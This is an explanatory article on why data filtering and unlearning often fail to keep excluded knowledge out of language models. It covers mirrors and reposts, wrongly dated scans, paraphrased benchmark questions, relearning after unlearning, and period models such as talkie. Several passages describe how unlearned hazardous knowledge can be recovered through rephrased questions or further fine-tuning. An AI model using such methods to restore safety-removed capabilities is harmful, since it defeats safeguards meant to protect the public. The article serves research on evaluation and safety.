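# How excluded knowledge returns to AI models through indirect channels

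## Ways of keeping knowledge out of a model, and what success means

A large language model is an AI model that produces text, and it gets nearly all of its knowledge from the text it was trained on. Developers sometimes want a model to lack some of that knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, the answers to an exam, a private person's address, or everything that happened after 1930. Exclusion is any deliberate attempt to leave a model without certain knowledge. Developers can filter the data before training, or they can use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Both methods often work only partly. A fact deleted from one web page may still appear on many others, follow from facts that nobody deleted, or turn up when the finished model searches the web.

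### How a model comes to know something

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Language models train mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

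Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how a small model learns facts during training. They generated biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birth date, a birthplace and a university, and tested the model on sentence patterns it had never seen for the person in question. A correct answer therefore showed that the model knew the fact and had not just memorized a sentence. The model first learned only which answers were common overall. It then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it began to connect individuals with their own details. Deleting a sentence may not keep a fact out of a model, because the model can learn the fact from any other sentence that states it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency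 of a fact in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, which suggests that famous facts are the hardest to keep out.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data. Developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant or a specialist, and it can also add facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, so for a while they accepted the correct name of the cure and rejected a false one but could not produce the name themselves. A model that cannot produce an answer may therefore still have much of it stored in its weights. When the researchers then trained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new one but also kept confirming the old one. Fine-tuning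 also damages existing knowledge. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, training on facts about new people quickly corrupted what the model had stored about earlier ones.

A model can also use knowledge that is not in its weights but in its prompt, the text it receives when it is used. This includes the user's question and any documents or search results that the surrounding software adds. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, but while the text is there, models often use it more flexibly than facts learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences about fictional celebrities, with the name first and the description second, then asked it to choose the right name for a description. The model scored near zero after fine-tuning on the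 sentences but got nearly everything right when the same sentences were in the prompt.

### Why developers exclude knowledge, and how

Safety is one reason to keep knowledge out of a model. OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot rely on monitoring what users do with it.

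Fair testing is another reason to exclude knowledge, because a model that has read the answers shows only that it can remember them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931. They then showed it a few example programs in Python, a language created decades later, and asked it to write its own. It solved a small share of the problems, always with one-line programs or slight edits of the examples. The low score is still informative because the model had no code in its training data to recall.

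Some researchers want a model of a past period for its own sake. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that when scholars use modern models to study history, the models lean towards modern style and vocabulary, and their apparent foresight may be memorized knowledge of later events. The researchers therefore used a date cutoff and trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, only on text from 1700 to 1913.

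Privacy and copyright are also reasons to keep knowledge out of a model. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering trained models, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that lawyers still dispute that interpretation. Some developers remove personal data before anyone asks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a new model's pretraining data.

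Filtering at this scale has to be automated. Anthropic used a small AI classifier to scan an entire pretraining corpus for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because its more accurate classifier, built on a much larger model, would have cost too much to run. Most filters judge whole documents, so they miss fragments of the excluded subject in the documents they keep. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a 2019 model, learned basic French from scraps of the language in English pages. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

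Website owners can ask automated crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large web corpus, dropped every document whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, and trained a model on the remaining 92 percent of the text. Its average score on ten general benchmarks was 42.8 percent, against 42.5 for a model trained on everything. When they also dropped 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6, and the model did no worse on questions about political claims and facts that change over time. The researchers attributed this to republished articles and to other sources for the same facts. However, the models trained without the blocked sites reproduced less text from *The New York Times* and did worse on facts that come from tables and lists.

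Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer needs a forget set (examples of what the model should lose) and usually a retain set (examples of what it should keep). The simplest methods run training backwards on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it, and train normally on the retain set. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an early attempt from 2023, in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich estimated what a model would have written had it never read about Harry Potter, then trained the model on those estimates. Other researchers later recovered some of the lost material just by changing the format of the questions.

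### Three meanings of success

The opt-outs in Fan and colleagues' experiment worked for a publisher that wanted its pages left alone, but probably not for one that wanted to keep all its reporters' findings out of the model.

Keeping knowledge out of a model can mean that the developer did not train on a given document, that a given fact is not in the weights, or that a given capability is not available to a user. These claims need different evidence. Good records of the training data can show whether the developer trained on a document. Whether a fact is in the weights has to be checked in the model itself, because the fact could have come from other text. What a user can do depends on the whole product, including filters that block answers and search tools that supply them.

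CommonCanvas, an image generator that Bogen and colleagues discuss, shows that excluding material from training doesn't always keep the knowledge out of a model's weights or outputs. Its developers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, so the training data included no unlicensed copies of copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse. But some of the licensed pictures were people's own photographs that showed Mickey. The model learned from these what he looks like, and anyone who types "Mickey Mouse" gets a recognizable picture of him.

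An output filter may keep users from a fact that the weights still contain. Conversely, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without certain hazardous biology information could still use it when a prompt supplied it.

Which claim matters depends on the reason for the exclusion. If a person objects that a company used her data without consent, leaving the data out may fully remedy the complaint, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that other people agreed to share. For an exam, the answers must be missing from both the weights and the prompt. For weapons, the goal is to limit what a malicious user can do with the product, and a clean training set is only a means to that goal.

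### The oracle model

Suppose an unlearned model scores 30 percent on a four-option quiz about the subject it was meant to lose. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and general knowledge helps rule out implausible options, so the score alone does not show whether the model still has any of the excluded knowledge. The natural comparison is with an oracle model, trained in the same way but without the excluded data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did this on a small scale by training one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its oracle on the English alone.

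For a large model this usually costs too much, because it means repeating pretraining. Somebody also has to decide which data to exclude from the oracle's training. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a model without Spiderman may see photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and there is no obvious answer. The two models being compared should also differ only in the excluded data. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of compute, trained on web text. The twin did better on average even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and they suspect the causes are badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects. The gap between those two models is therefore a poor measure of what the cutoff date removed.

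Even if a model's outputs matched an oracle's perfectly, that would not prove that the knowledge was gone. Lee and colleagues trained their bilingual model until its outputs were almost the same as the oracle's, then trained both models on Korean text. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster, because its weights still held some knowledge of the language that comparing outputs could not detect.

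### Removal as a statement about information

Deeb and Roger define successful unlearning by a model's weights rather than its answers. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, as it was, or in 1949. Suppose there were another history in which it was founded in 1949 and every book and web page said so. If one model were trained in each history and both then went through the same unlearning method, success would mean that nobody could tell from the resulting weights which history a model came from. The weights would still differ because training involves chance, but the differences would not depend on the founding year.

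In symbols, let Y be the answer to the question, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the weights and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If both years are equally likely beforehand, H(Y) is one bit. If I is zero, someone with full access to the weights still has only even odds of naming the right year. If that person could name it nine times out of ten, the weights would contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

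The definition lets that person do anything with the weights, including asking the model questions in any form, inspecting the network's inner workings and training it further. This makes it far stricter than requiring the model not to state the answer. A method that teaches the model to give the wrong year every time fails the definition, because with only two options a reliably wrong answer reveals the right one. Perfect filtering meets the definition without any unlearning, since the weights cannot depend on an answer that nothing in the training text reflects.

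Deeb and Roger restrict the criterion to questions that are practically impossible to guess. A model with general knowledge of the WHO and history can rule out a founding date a million years ago. It can also infer that the WHO was founded after 1940 if it retains the facts that the WHO is a United Nations agency and that the United Nations dates from 1945. The mutual information would then be above zero even if the developer had removed every mention of the founding. To reduce it, the developer would also have to remove information about the United Nations, and then anything that points to the United Nations. General knowledge doesn't help a model choose between 1948 and 1949, so any information about that choice must come from text that gives the date, if only by mentioning an anniversary.

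This works much better for a single fact, such as a founding year, than for a dangerous skill, which consists of many facts that partly imply one another. Deeb and Roger had to remove questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of proxies for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, before they could use it, because some questions tested skills and others relied on the same facts as each other. No one can calculate the mutual information for a real model either, because the model has only one history. Deeb and Roger instead estimate it by fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and checking whether others come back.

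Excluded knowledge can return at several points between the gathering of the data and the moment when someone uses the model.

| Channel | Point at which it acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies | Data collection | A mirror, a repost or a wrongly dated scan of an excluded document stays in the data |
| Paraphrases | Data collection | Another text gives the same content in different words |
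| Inference from related facts | Training and use | The model works out the missing fact from facts that remain |
| Other models' outputs | Training and later fine-tuning | A model that has the knowledge passes it on through text or probabilities |
| Relearning | Later fine-tuning | Some further training brings back what unlearning had hidden |
| New teaching | Later fine-tuning | Someone trains a filtered model on the material it never saw |
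| Search and other tools | Use | The system finds the knowledge and puts it into the prompt |

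## Surviving copies: mirrors, lost labels and wrong dates

Excluded knowledge returns most directly when a copy of the excluded document stays in the training data. Developers can't read billions of documents, so they often use a document's source website, a code inside it, or its date in a library catalogue to decide whether to leave it out. Any of these can be missing or wrong on a copy whose text is intact.

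### Opt-outs and mirrors

A robots.txt file covers only the site it is on. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers but a site that allows them reposts one of its articles, a crawler that obeys robots.txt will skip the newspaper and collect the repost. The same happens with mirrors, which are complete copies of a site at another address.

Open Future (2024), a European policy group, calls this kind of signal location-based and describes it as simpler and cheaper for rights holders who run their own sites. The alternative is to attach the signal to the work itself, for example in an image file's metadata (information about the picture stored with it). Ed Newton-Rex (2024) argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that neither kind controls copies. He is a composer and not a neutral party, since he wants AI companies to ask permission before they train on anyone's work, but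 his examples are hard to dispute. A photographer's picture may appear in an advertisement on another site, and readers share screenshots of newspaper articles on social media. The social network X strips some metadata from images when users upload them, and plain text has no place for metadata.

Software can also compute an identifier, such as the International Standard Content Code, from a work's content, and developers could look it up in a register of opted-out works. Stripping the metadata would not change this identifier. Newton-Rex objects that automatic recognition would still miss altered versions, bootleg recordings of concerts, and parts of a larger work, such as the lyrics in a song.

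A copy is also likely to end up on a site that doesn't block AI crawlers, because most sites don't. Newton-Rex quotes July 2024 figures from the internet company Cloudflare, which found that 40 percent of the ten most visited sites it handled blocked AI bots, but only about 9 percent of the top 10,000 and 3 percent of the top million did. Thunderbit (2026), a company that sells web-scraping software, read the robots.txt files of 7,248 leading sites and found that about 20 percent blocked at least one AI crawler. The figure was 47 percent among news organizations and 88 percent among German ones. The site that first publishes a German news story therefore probably blocks at least one AI crawler, but an ordinary site that reposts the story probably doesn't.

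Few studies have directly counted how many blocked pages reach training sets through copies. The closest evidence is Fan and colleagues' experiment, where republished articles seem to have helped make up for the missing news publishers.

Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) lists this as a normal step in preparing data. But the purpose of the step is to avoid repetition, so developers usually keep one copy of each text. If the original was blocked, that copy is a repost.

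Lawmakers have so far concentrated on which signals should count. European Union law lets rights holders opt out of general text and data mining, but for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable. No standard form has emerged, according to the law firm D Young & Co, and *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, issued in March 2026 by the news standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques. The European Commission has consulted on a list of signals that AI developers should respect, according to the picture agencies' association CEPIC. An agreed list would make compliance easier to check, but a robots.txt file would still cover only the site it is on.

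The British government considered an opt-out system, possibly with a "do not train" register of works. It set the idea aside to gather more evidence, partly because respondents to its consultation objected that opting out would be "impossible at scale across multiple platforms and copies", in the words of a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons.

### Canary strings

A canary string is part of the text, so it works at any web address as long as people who copy the text copy the string too. The researchers behind BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced the idea in 2022 by putting a unique string of digits and letters in the test files so that developers could find and drop every document that contained it. According to the online post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own longer ones, so that a filter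 for the old string would also catch the new tests. Some writers of blog posts about AI evaluation added it as well.

If someone pastes a test question into a forum without the string, the filter will miss that copy. The filter also works only if developers use it, and their record is poor. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all reproduced the BIG-bench string, as did the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post by the same writer, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce the string reliably and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

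Dave Orr of Google replied that the company filters by the text of benchmark questions rather than by canary string. He considers this stronger because it should catch online discussion of a question, or a model's worked answer to it, even without the string. He added that he would do both if it were up to him. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's method is weaker because it can miss any benchmark that Google did not think to exclude.

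The two filters miss different copies. Text matching finds a question that has lost its label, but only if the developer already has the question, and rewording can prevent a match. A canary filter can remove a benchmark the developer has never heard of if the label is still there. Searching for a fixed string takes little compute, so developers have little reason not to use both filters. Anthropic's case is harder to explain because, as the post notes, the company's public statements often suggest that it does filter by canary strings.

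A model can't produce the canary string by luck, because a string of 32 hexadecimal digits, a common length for such codes, has 16³² possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If a model recites the right one with no search tool and no copy in the prompt, its training data contained the string. But the model may have learned it from blog posts and arguments about canary strings rather than from text that included test questions, so the recitation isn't enough to conclude that Google trained on a broad set of benchmarks.

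A developer may have filtered for the string even if its model can recite it, because a filter that looks for an exact match can miss a page where a line break or stray space splits the string. A model that fails to recite the string may still have been trained on the benchmark, either from copies without the string or from too few copies with it for the model to memorize it.

Test designers can avoid the problem by never publishing the questions. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation that keeps outside testers' questions in a cryptographic "box", where developers cannot use them to improve later models.

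### The chance that one copy survives

Even a very accurate filter will probably miss something if there are enough copies. Suppose an excluded document exists in k copies and the filter catches each one with probability r, independently of the others. It catches all of them with probability r × r × ... × r, or rᵏ, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − rᵏ.

If a filter catches 99 percent of copies (r = 0.99) and there are 100 copies (k = 100), the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.366, or about 63 percent. With a thousand copies, survival is almost certain. For that chance to fall to 1 percent with a hundred copies, the filter could miss only about one copy in 10,000.

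Real copies are not independent. If all hundred are identical and the filter judges only their text, it will catch all of them or none. The chance that any survive falls to 1 percent, but a failure leaves a hundred copies in the data instead of one or two, which is more damaging because repetition helps a model learn a fact.

Assuming that a filter catches or misses each copy independently can also understate the risk. A filter with an average success rate of 99 percent may catch the same 99 of 100 copies every time and always miss the other one, because it is on a mirror outside the list of blocked sites.

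| How 100 copies relate to each other, with an average catch rate of 99 percent | Chance that any survive | Number surviving when the filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten groups of ten identical copies | 10% | Ten, or rarely more |
| All identical | 1% | All 100 |
| 99 that the filter always catches, one that it always misses | 100% | One |

In every row, an average of one copy survives, so a developer who knows only that a filter catches 99 percent of copies cannot tell how likely it is that the document is gone. The developer would also need to know which kinds of copy the filter misses and whether it misses them together.

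### A model that should know nothing after 1930

Such failures are easy to see in models trained only on text from before a cutoff date, because anyone can recognize a later fact. Talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens, none of which should have dated from after 1930. When they asked it who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, the answer was Franklin D. Roosevelt, followed by three New Deal laws. Text from 1930 or earlier might have been enough to predict Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but hardly the names of the laws. Some details were wrong, such as the date of 1935 for the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed in 1933. Talkie had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

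This happened even though Levine and colleagues had filtered the text for anachronisms. Their classifier used n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters, to flag documents that were probably too modern. Phrases such as "the Second World War" are common in later writing and rare or absent before 1931. But the filter classified whole documents, and a single modern footnote changes very few of the n-grams in a long book. A later text about an old subject may also contain hardly any such phrases.

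**Wrong dates.** Leaks can come from modern documents with early dates in their catalogue entries. Luo and colleagues traced two such leaks in TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff. One was that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The other, in an early version, was that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The likely sources were a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series dated 1882, and one of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, dated 1789. The filter dated a book by its year of printing, but it could date a volume in a series by the year the series began, so every later volume of a long-running series could pass.

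The same weakness affects models built for economics, where researchers want to test forecasts on events that can't appear in the model's training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) allows a text σ into pretraining or fine-tuning only if date(σ) ≤ τ, where τ is the cutoff. This rule keeps out all later text only if date(σ) is the true date of everything in the document, which a catalogue may not record. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, used a language model to date texts from their bibliographic information. That can help when a record is vague, but it can't detect a later passage that the record doesn't mention.

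**Later additions.** A correctly dated book can still contain newer text, because editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue notes. Luo and colleagues point to an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". They used a set of rules to remove library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their own data. An editor's footnote is harder to remove this way because it looks like the rest of the page.

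**Text recognition.** Old books reach a model through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, a model trained on conventional OCR output achieved only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer systems built on AI models that read images make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page, so the transcription tool can introduce a leak even when the book itself is clean. Levine and colleagues are now building their own OCR system for old texts.

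**Modern models as teachers.** Fine-tuning talkie on ordinary example conversations would have brought in modern knowledge and manners, so Levine and colleagues started with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and finally trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The modern influence was visible in an earlier, 7-billion-weight version, which, after this training, wrote in numbered lists like those in online articles.

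A judge that only gives scores passes on much less than a model that writes the training text, though it can still reward a modern style. Luo and colleagues tried to exclude both influences. They accepted an answer into their training set only if every word came from the pre-1913 passage it was based on or from a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked these for leaks. The researchers then trained their own 1913 model to write the rest, which gave 287,860 pairs. The resulting model was competitive with GPT-1900, a period model trained on freely written modern answers, although GPT-1900 won slightly more than half of the direct comparisons.

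*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that needs fewer resources, in which a small modern model screened existing fine-tuning examples and kept only those it classed as timeless. Most examples passed because they were largely about formatting, mathematics and code. Luo and colleagues consider this kind of screening insufficient for a historical model because removing modern facts leaves modern habits of language in place.

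### How much leaks, and when it matters

Luo and colleagues measured leaks by asking several period models about 1,744 historical events. Their strict rule required a model to give the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. Their relaxed rule did not require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff recalled (strict / relaxed) | Events after the cutoff recalled (strict / relaxed) |
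|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Talkie's leaks are small compared with the information it retains about its own period, so its filtering removed most of the later material. But the table can't show that a training set was clean. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score means little, because it could recall almost nothing from before its cutoff either. Talkie scored zero under the strict rule although it plainly had information about the New Deal, and in an earlier run of the same test it had given the right year, 1933. As period models grow and retain more of their training data, leaks that don't show now may start to appear in their answers.

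The number of such models is growing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists several others, including Ranke-4B and ChronoGPT. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Levine and colleagues hoped to follow talkie with a larger, GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and said they were developing better classifiers to find leaks.

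How clean the data must be depends on the use. A historian who wants period prose can still use a model trained on some text about the United Nations. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That test needs much cleaner data, because a success would count for little if the theory had been in the training data. TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff is early enough for a version of the test, but one of its source collections contains Royal Society papers up to 1996, and only the date filter keeps the later ones out.

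## Paraphrases and other texts with the same content

Even if a developer finds every copy of a document, other texts may give the same content in different words. Most research on this problem uses benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, because a higher score shows that the reworded text helped. Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data (decontamination), but most of their filters compare wording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded test questions until the filters no longer caught them.

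### How filters compare texts

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question:

> A baker has 48 rolls. She sells 15 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?

The answer is 3. Somewhere in the training data is a paraphrase:

> A bakery starts the day with 48 rolls. Customers buy 15 before noon and double that number after lunch. What number of rolls remains?

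The most common filters look for shared n-grams. *MiST* (2026), a report on training language models for cybersecurity, describes a typical procedure. The developers lowercased all text, removed punctuation and listed every 13-gram in the benchmarks. They then flagged any training text that contained one of them. The baker question has 25 words, so it contains 13 runs of 13 words. The longest run it shares with the paraphrase is "48 rolls", so the filter would keep the paraphrase.

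Substring matching looks for identical stretches of text. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI counted a match of 50 characters as contamination for GPT-4. The two bakery questions share at most 11 characters in a row. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and dropped any training conversation that contained at least half of them. The paraphrased bakery question contains none of the phrases that this method would take from the original.

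MinHash is a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap as a whole. It treats each text as a set of words, or of short runs of words, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This is the number of elements the sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The bakery questions use 36 different words between them and share six ("a", "the", "and", "rolls", "48" and "15"), so J is about 0.17. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims, sets the threshold at 0.7. It notes that this misses paraphrases, so it also compares meaning.

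Filters that compare wording can also remove the wrong text. Suppose another document repeats the baker question but changes the numbers to 60 and 12. Its last 17 words match the original, so a 13-gram filter removes it, although its answer is 24, not 3. The paraphrase, whose answer is still 3, stays in the data.

To compare meaning, developers use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

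cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if the vectors u and v point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The two bakery questions would probably score high, but so might a different question about a baker, and the developer has to choose a threshold. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold worked even within one benchmark. At 0.8 the filter could pick out reworded questions in abstract algebra but had trouble with those in sociology. At 0.4 it would have flagged many algebra questions that were merely on the same subject.

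### Rephrased test questions

Yang and colleagues had a strong model such as GPT-4 reword each test question, and reword it again if a filter still caught it. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the paraphrases that the filter missed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. CodeLlama's score rose from 36.0 to 81.1 percent on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU worked nearly as well as training on the English paraphrase.

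These models were trained on the reworded questions many times (16 times for MMLU), so the experiment shows the effect of heavy exposure to paraphrases rather than their effect in ordinary training data. But Yang and colleagues also found reworded test questions in public datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. In the MATH benchmark, one training question is how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and one test question is how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11.

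Training data can contain near-copies of test questions even if nobody leaked the test. *soft contamination*, an early web version of a 2026 study of the open model Olmo 3, points out that people can independently invent similar examples. Translation can also produce duplicates in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, removed benchmark matches from the English source for one experiment but did not decontaminate the released corpus. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing exact copies of a question still leaves discussions of it and fragments of its solution.

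### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search for such texts so far, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They chose Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data are public. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This covers more than paraphrases. For example, one test item asks for a program that checks whether two lists share an element, and a training exercise that asks for all the shared elements counts as its duplicate.

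The researchers took a random 1 percent of the pretraining data and all the data from three later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For each test item, they selected the 0.1 percent of passages in each of five datasets with the highest cosine similarity to it, and gave either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these to a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked every pair that Flash had marked as a duplicate.

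Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs they labelled as the same task. It did worse when the test item was only a part or special case of the training item, missing 30.4 percent of these pairs for one benchmark and 16.5 percent for the other. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. They conclude that their counts are lower bounds. That is probably right, but wrongly accepted pairs could inflate the counts, because a test item counts as duplicated if the judge accepts even one of up to 500 candidates.

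They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the items in CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. Checking only the closest passage in each dataset would have lowered the CodeForces figure to 28 percent, so a shallow search can make a dataset look much cleaner than it is.

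Among these duplicates, 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs were different problems that the same algorithm solves. Restatements, paraphrases and translations, including translations between programming languages, together made up only about 30 percent for each benchmark. The headline figures therefore depend on the broad definition of a duplicate.

Standard filters caught very few of the confirmed pairs:

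| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already removed some matching texts and the researchers could only find what was left. Even so, a low match rate is little evidence of how many paraphrases the data contains. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a recent family of open models, scanned all their training data for text that overlapped with benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any source. Most of the matches they removed were near-exact copies, which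 such scans are good at finding.

Exact copies can also get through. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The ZebraLogic scores that Olmo's developers reported rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage. The developers have since fixed the error. Their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains that they concentrated on decontaminating an earlier stage, and that a mistake in preparing the text made the first version of their tool fail on one benchmark.

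### What duplicates do to a model

To test whether duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, they made duplicates by generating a new story from the same underlying clues, sometimes changing clues that did not affect the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate passages in Olmo's data with the highest cosine similarity to the test items.

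| Benchmark (score before) | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% |
| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
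| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% |

On MuSR, reworded mysteries helped the model as much as exact copies, and the gain of about 20 percentage points was just as large on the half of the mysteries it had never seen in any form. An evaluator therefore can't drop the duplicated questions and trust the score on the rest, because those are affected too. More generally, a text can help a model with excluded material that the text does not contain.

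But the results differ a lot between benchmarks. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic and MBPP experiments started from a model already trained on exact copies or duplicates of many test items. Some of the MuSR gain must come from the worked answers, because the model gained about 16 points instead of 20 when the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

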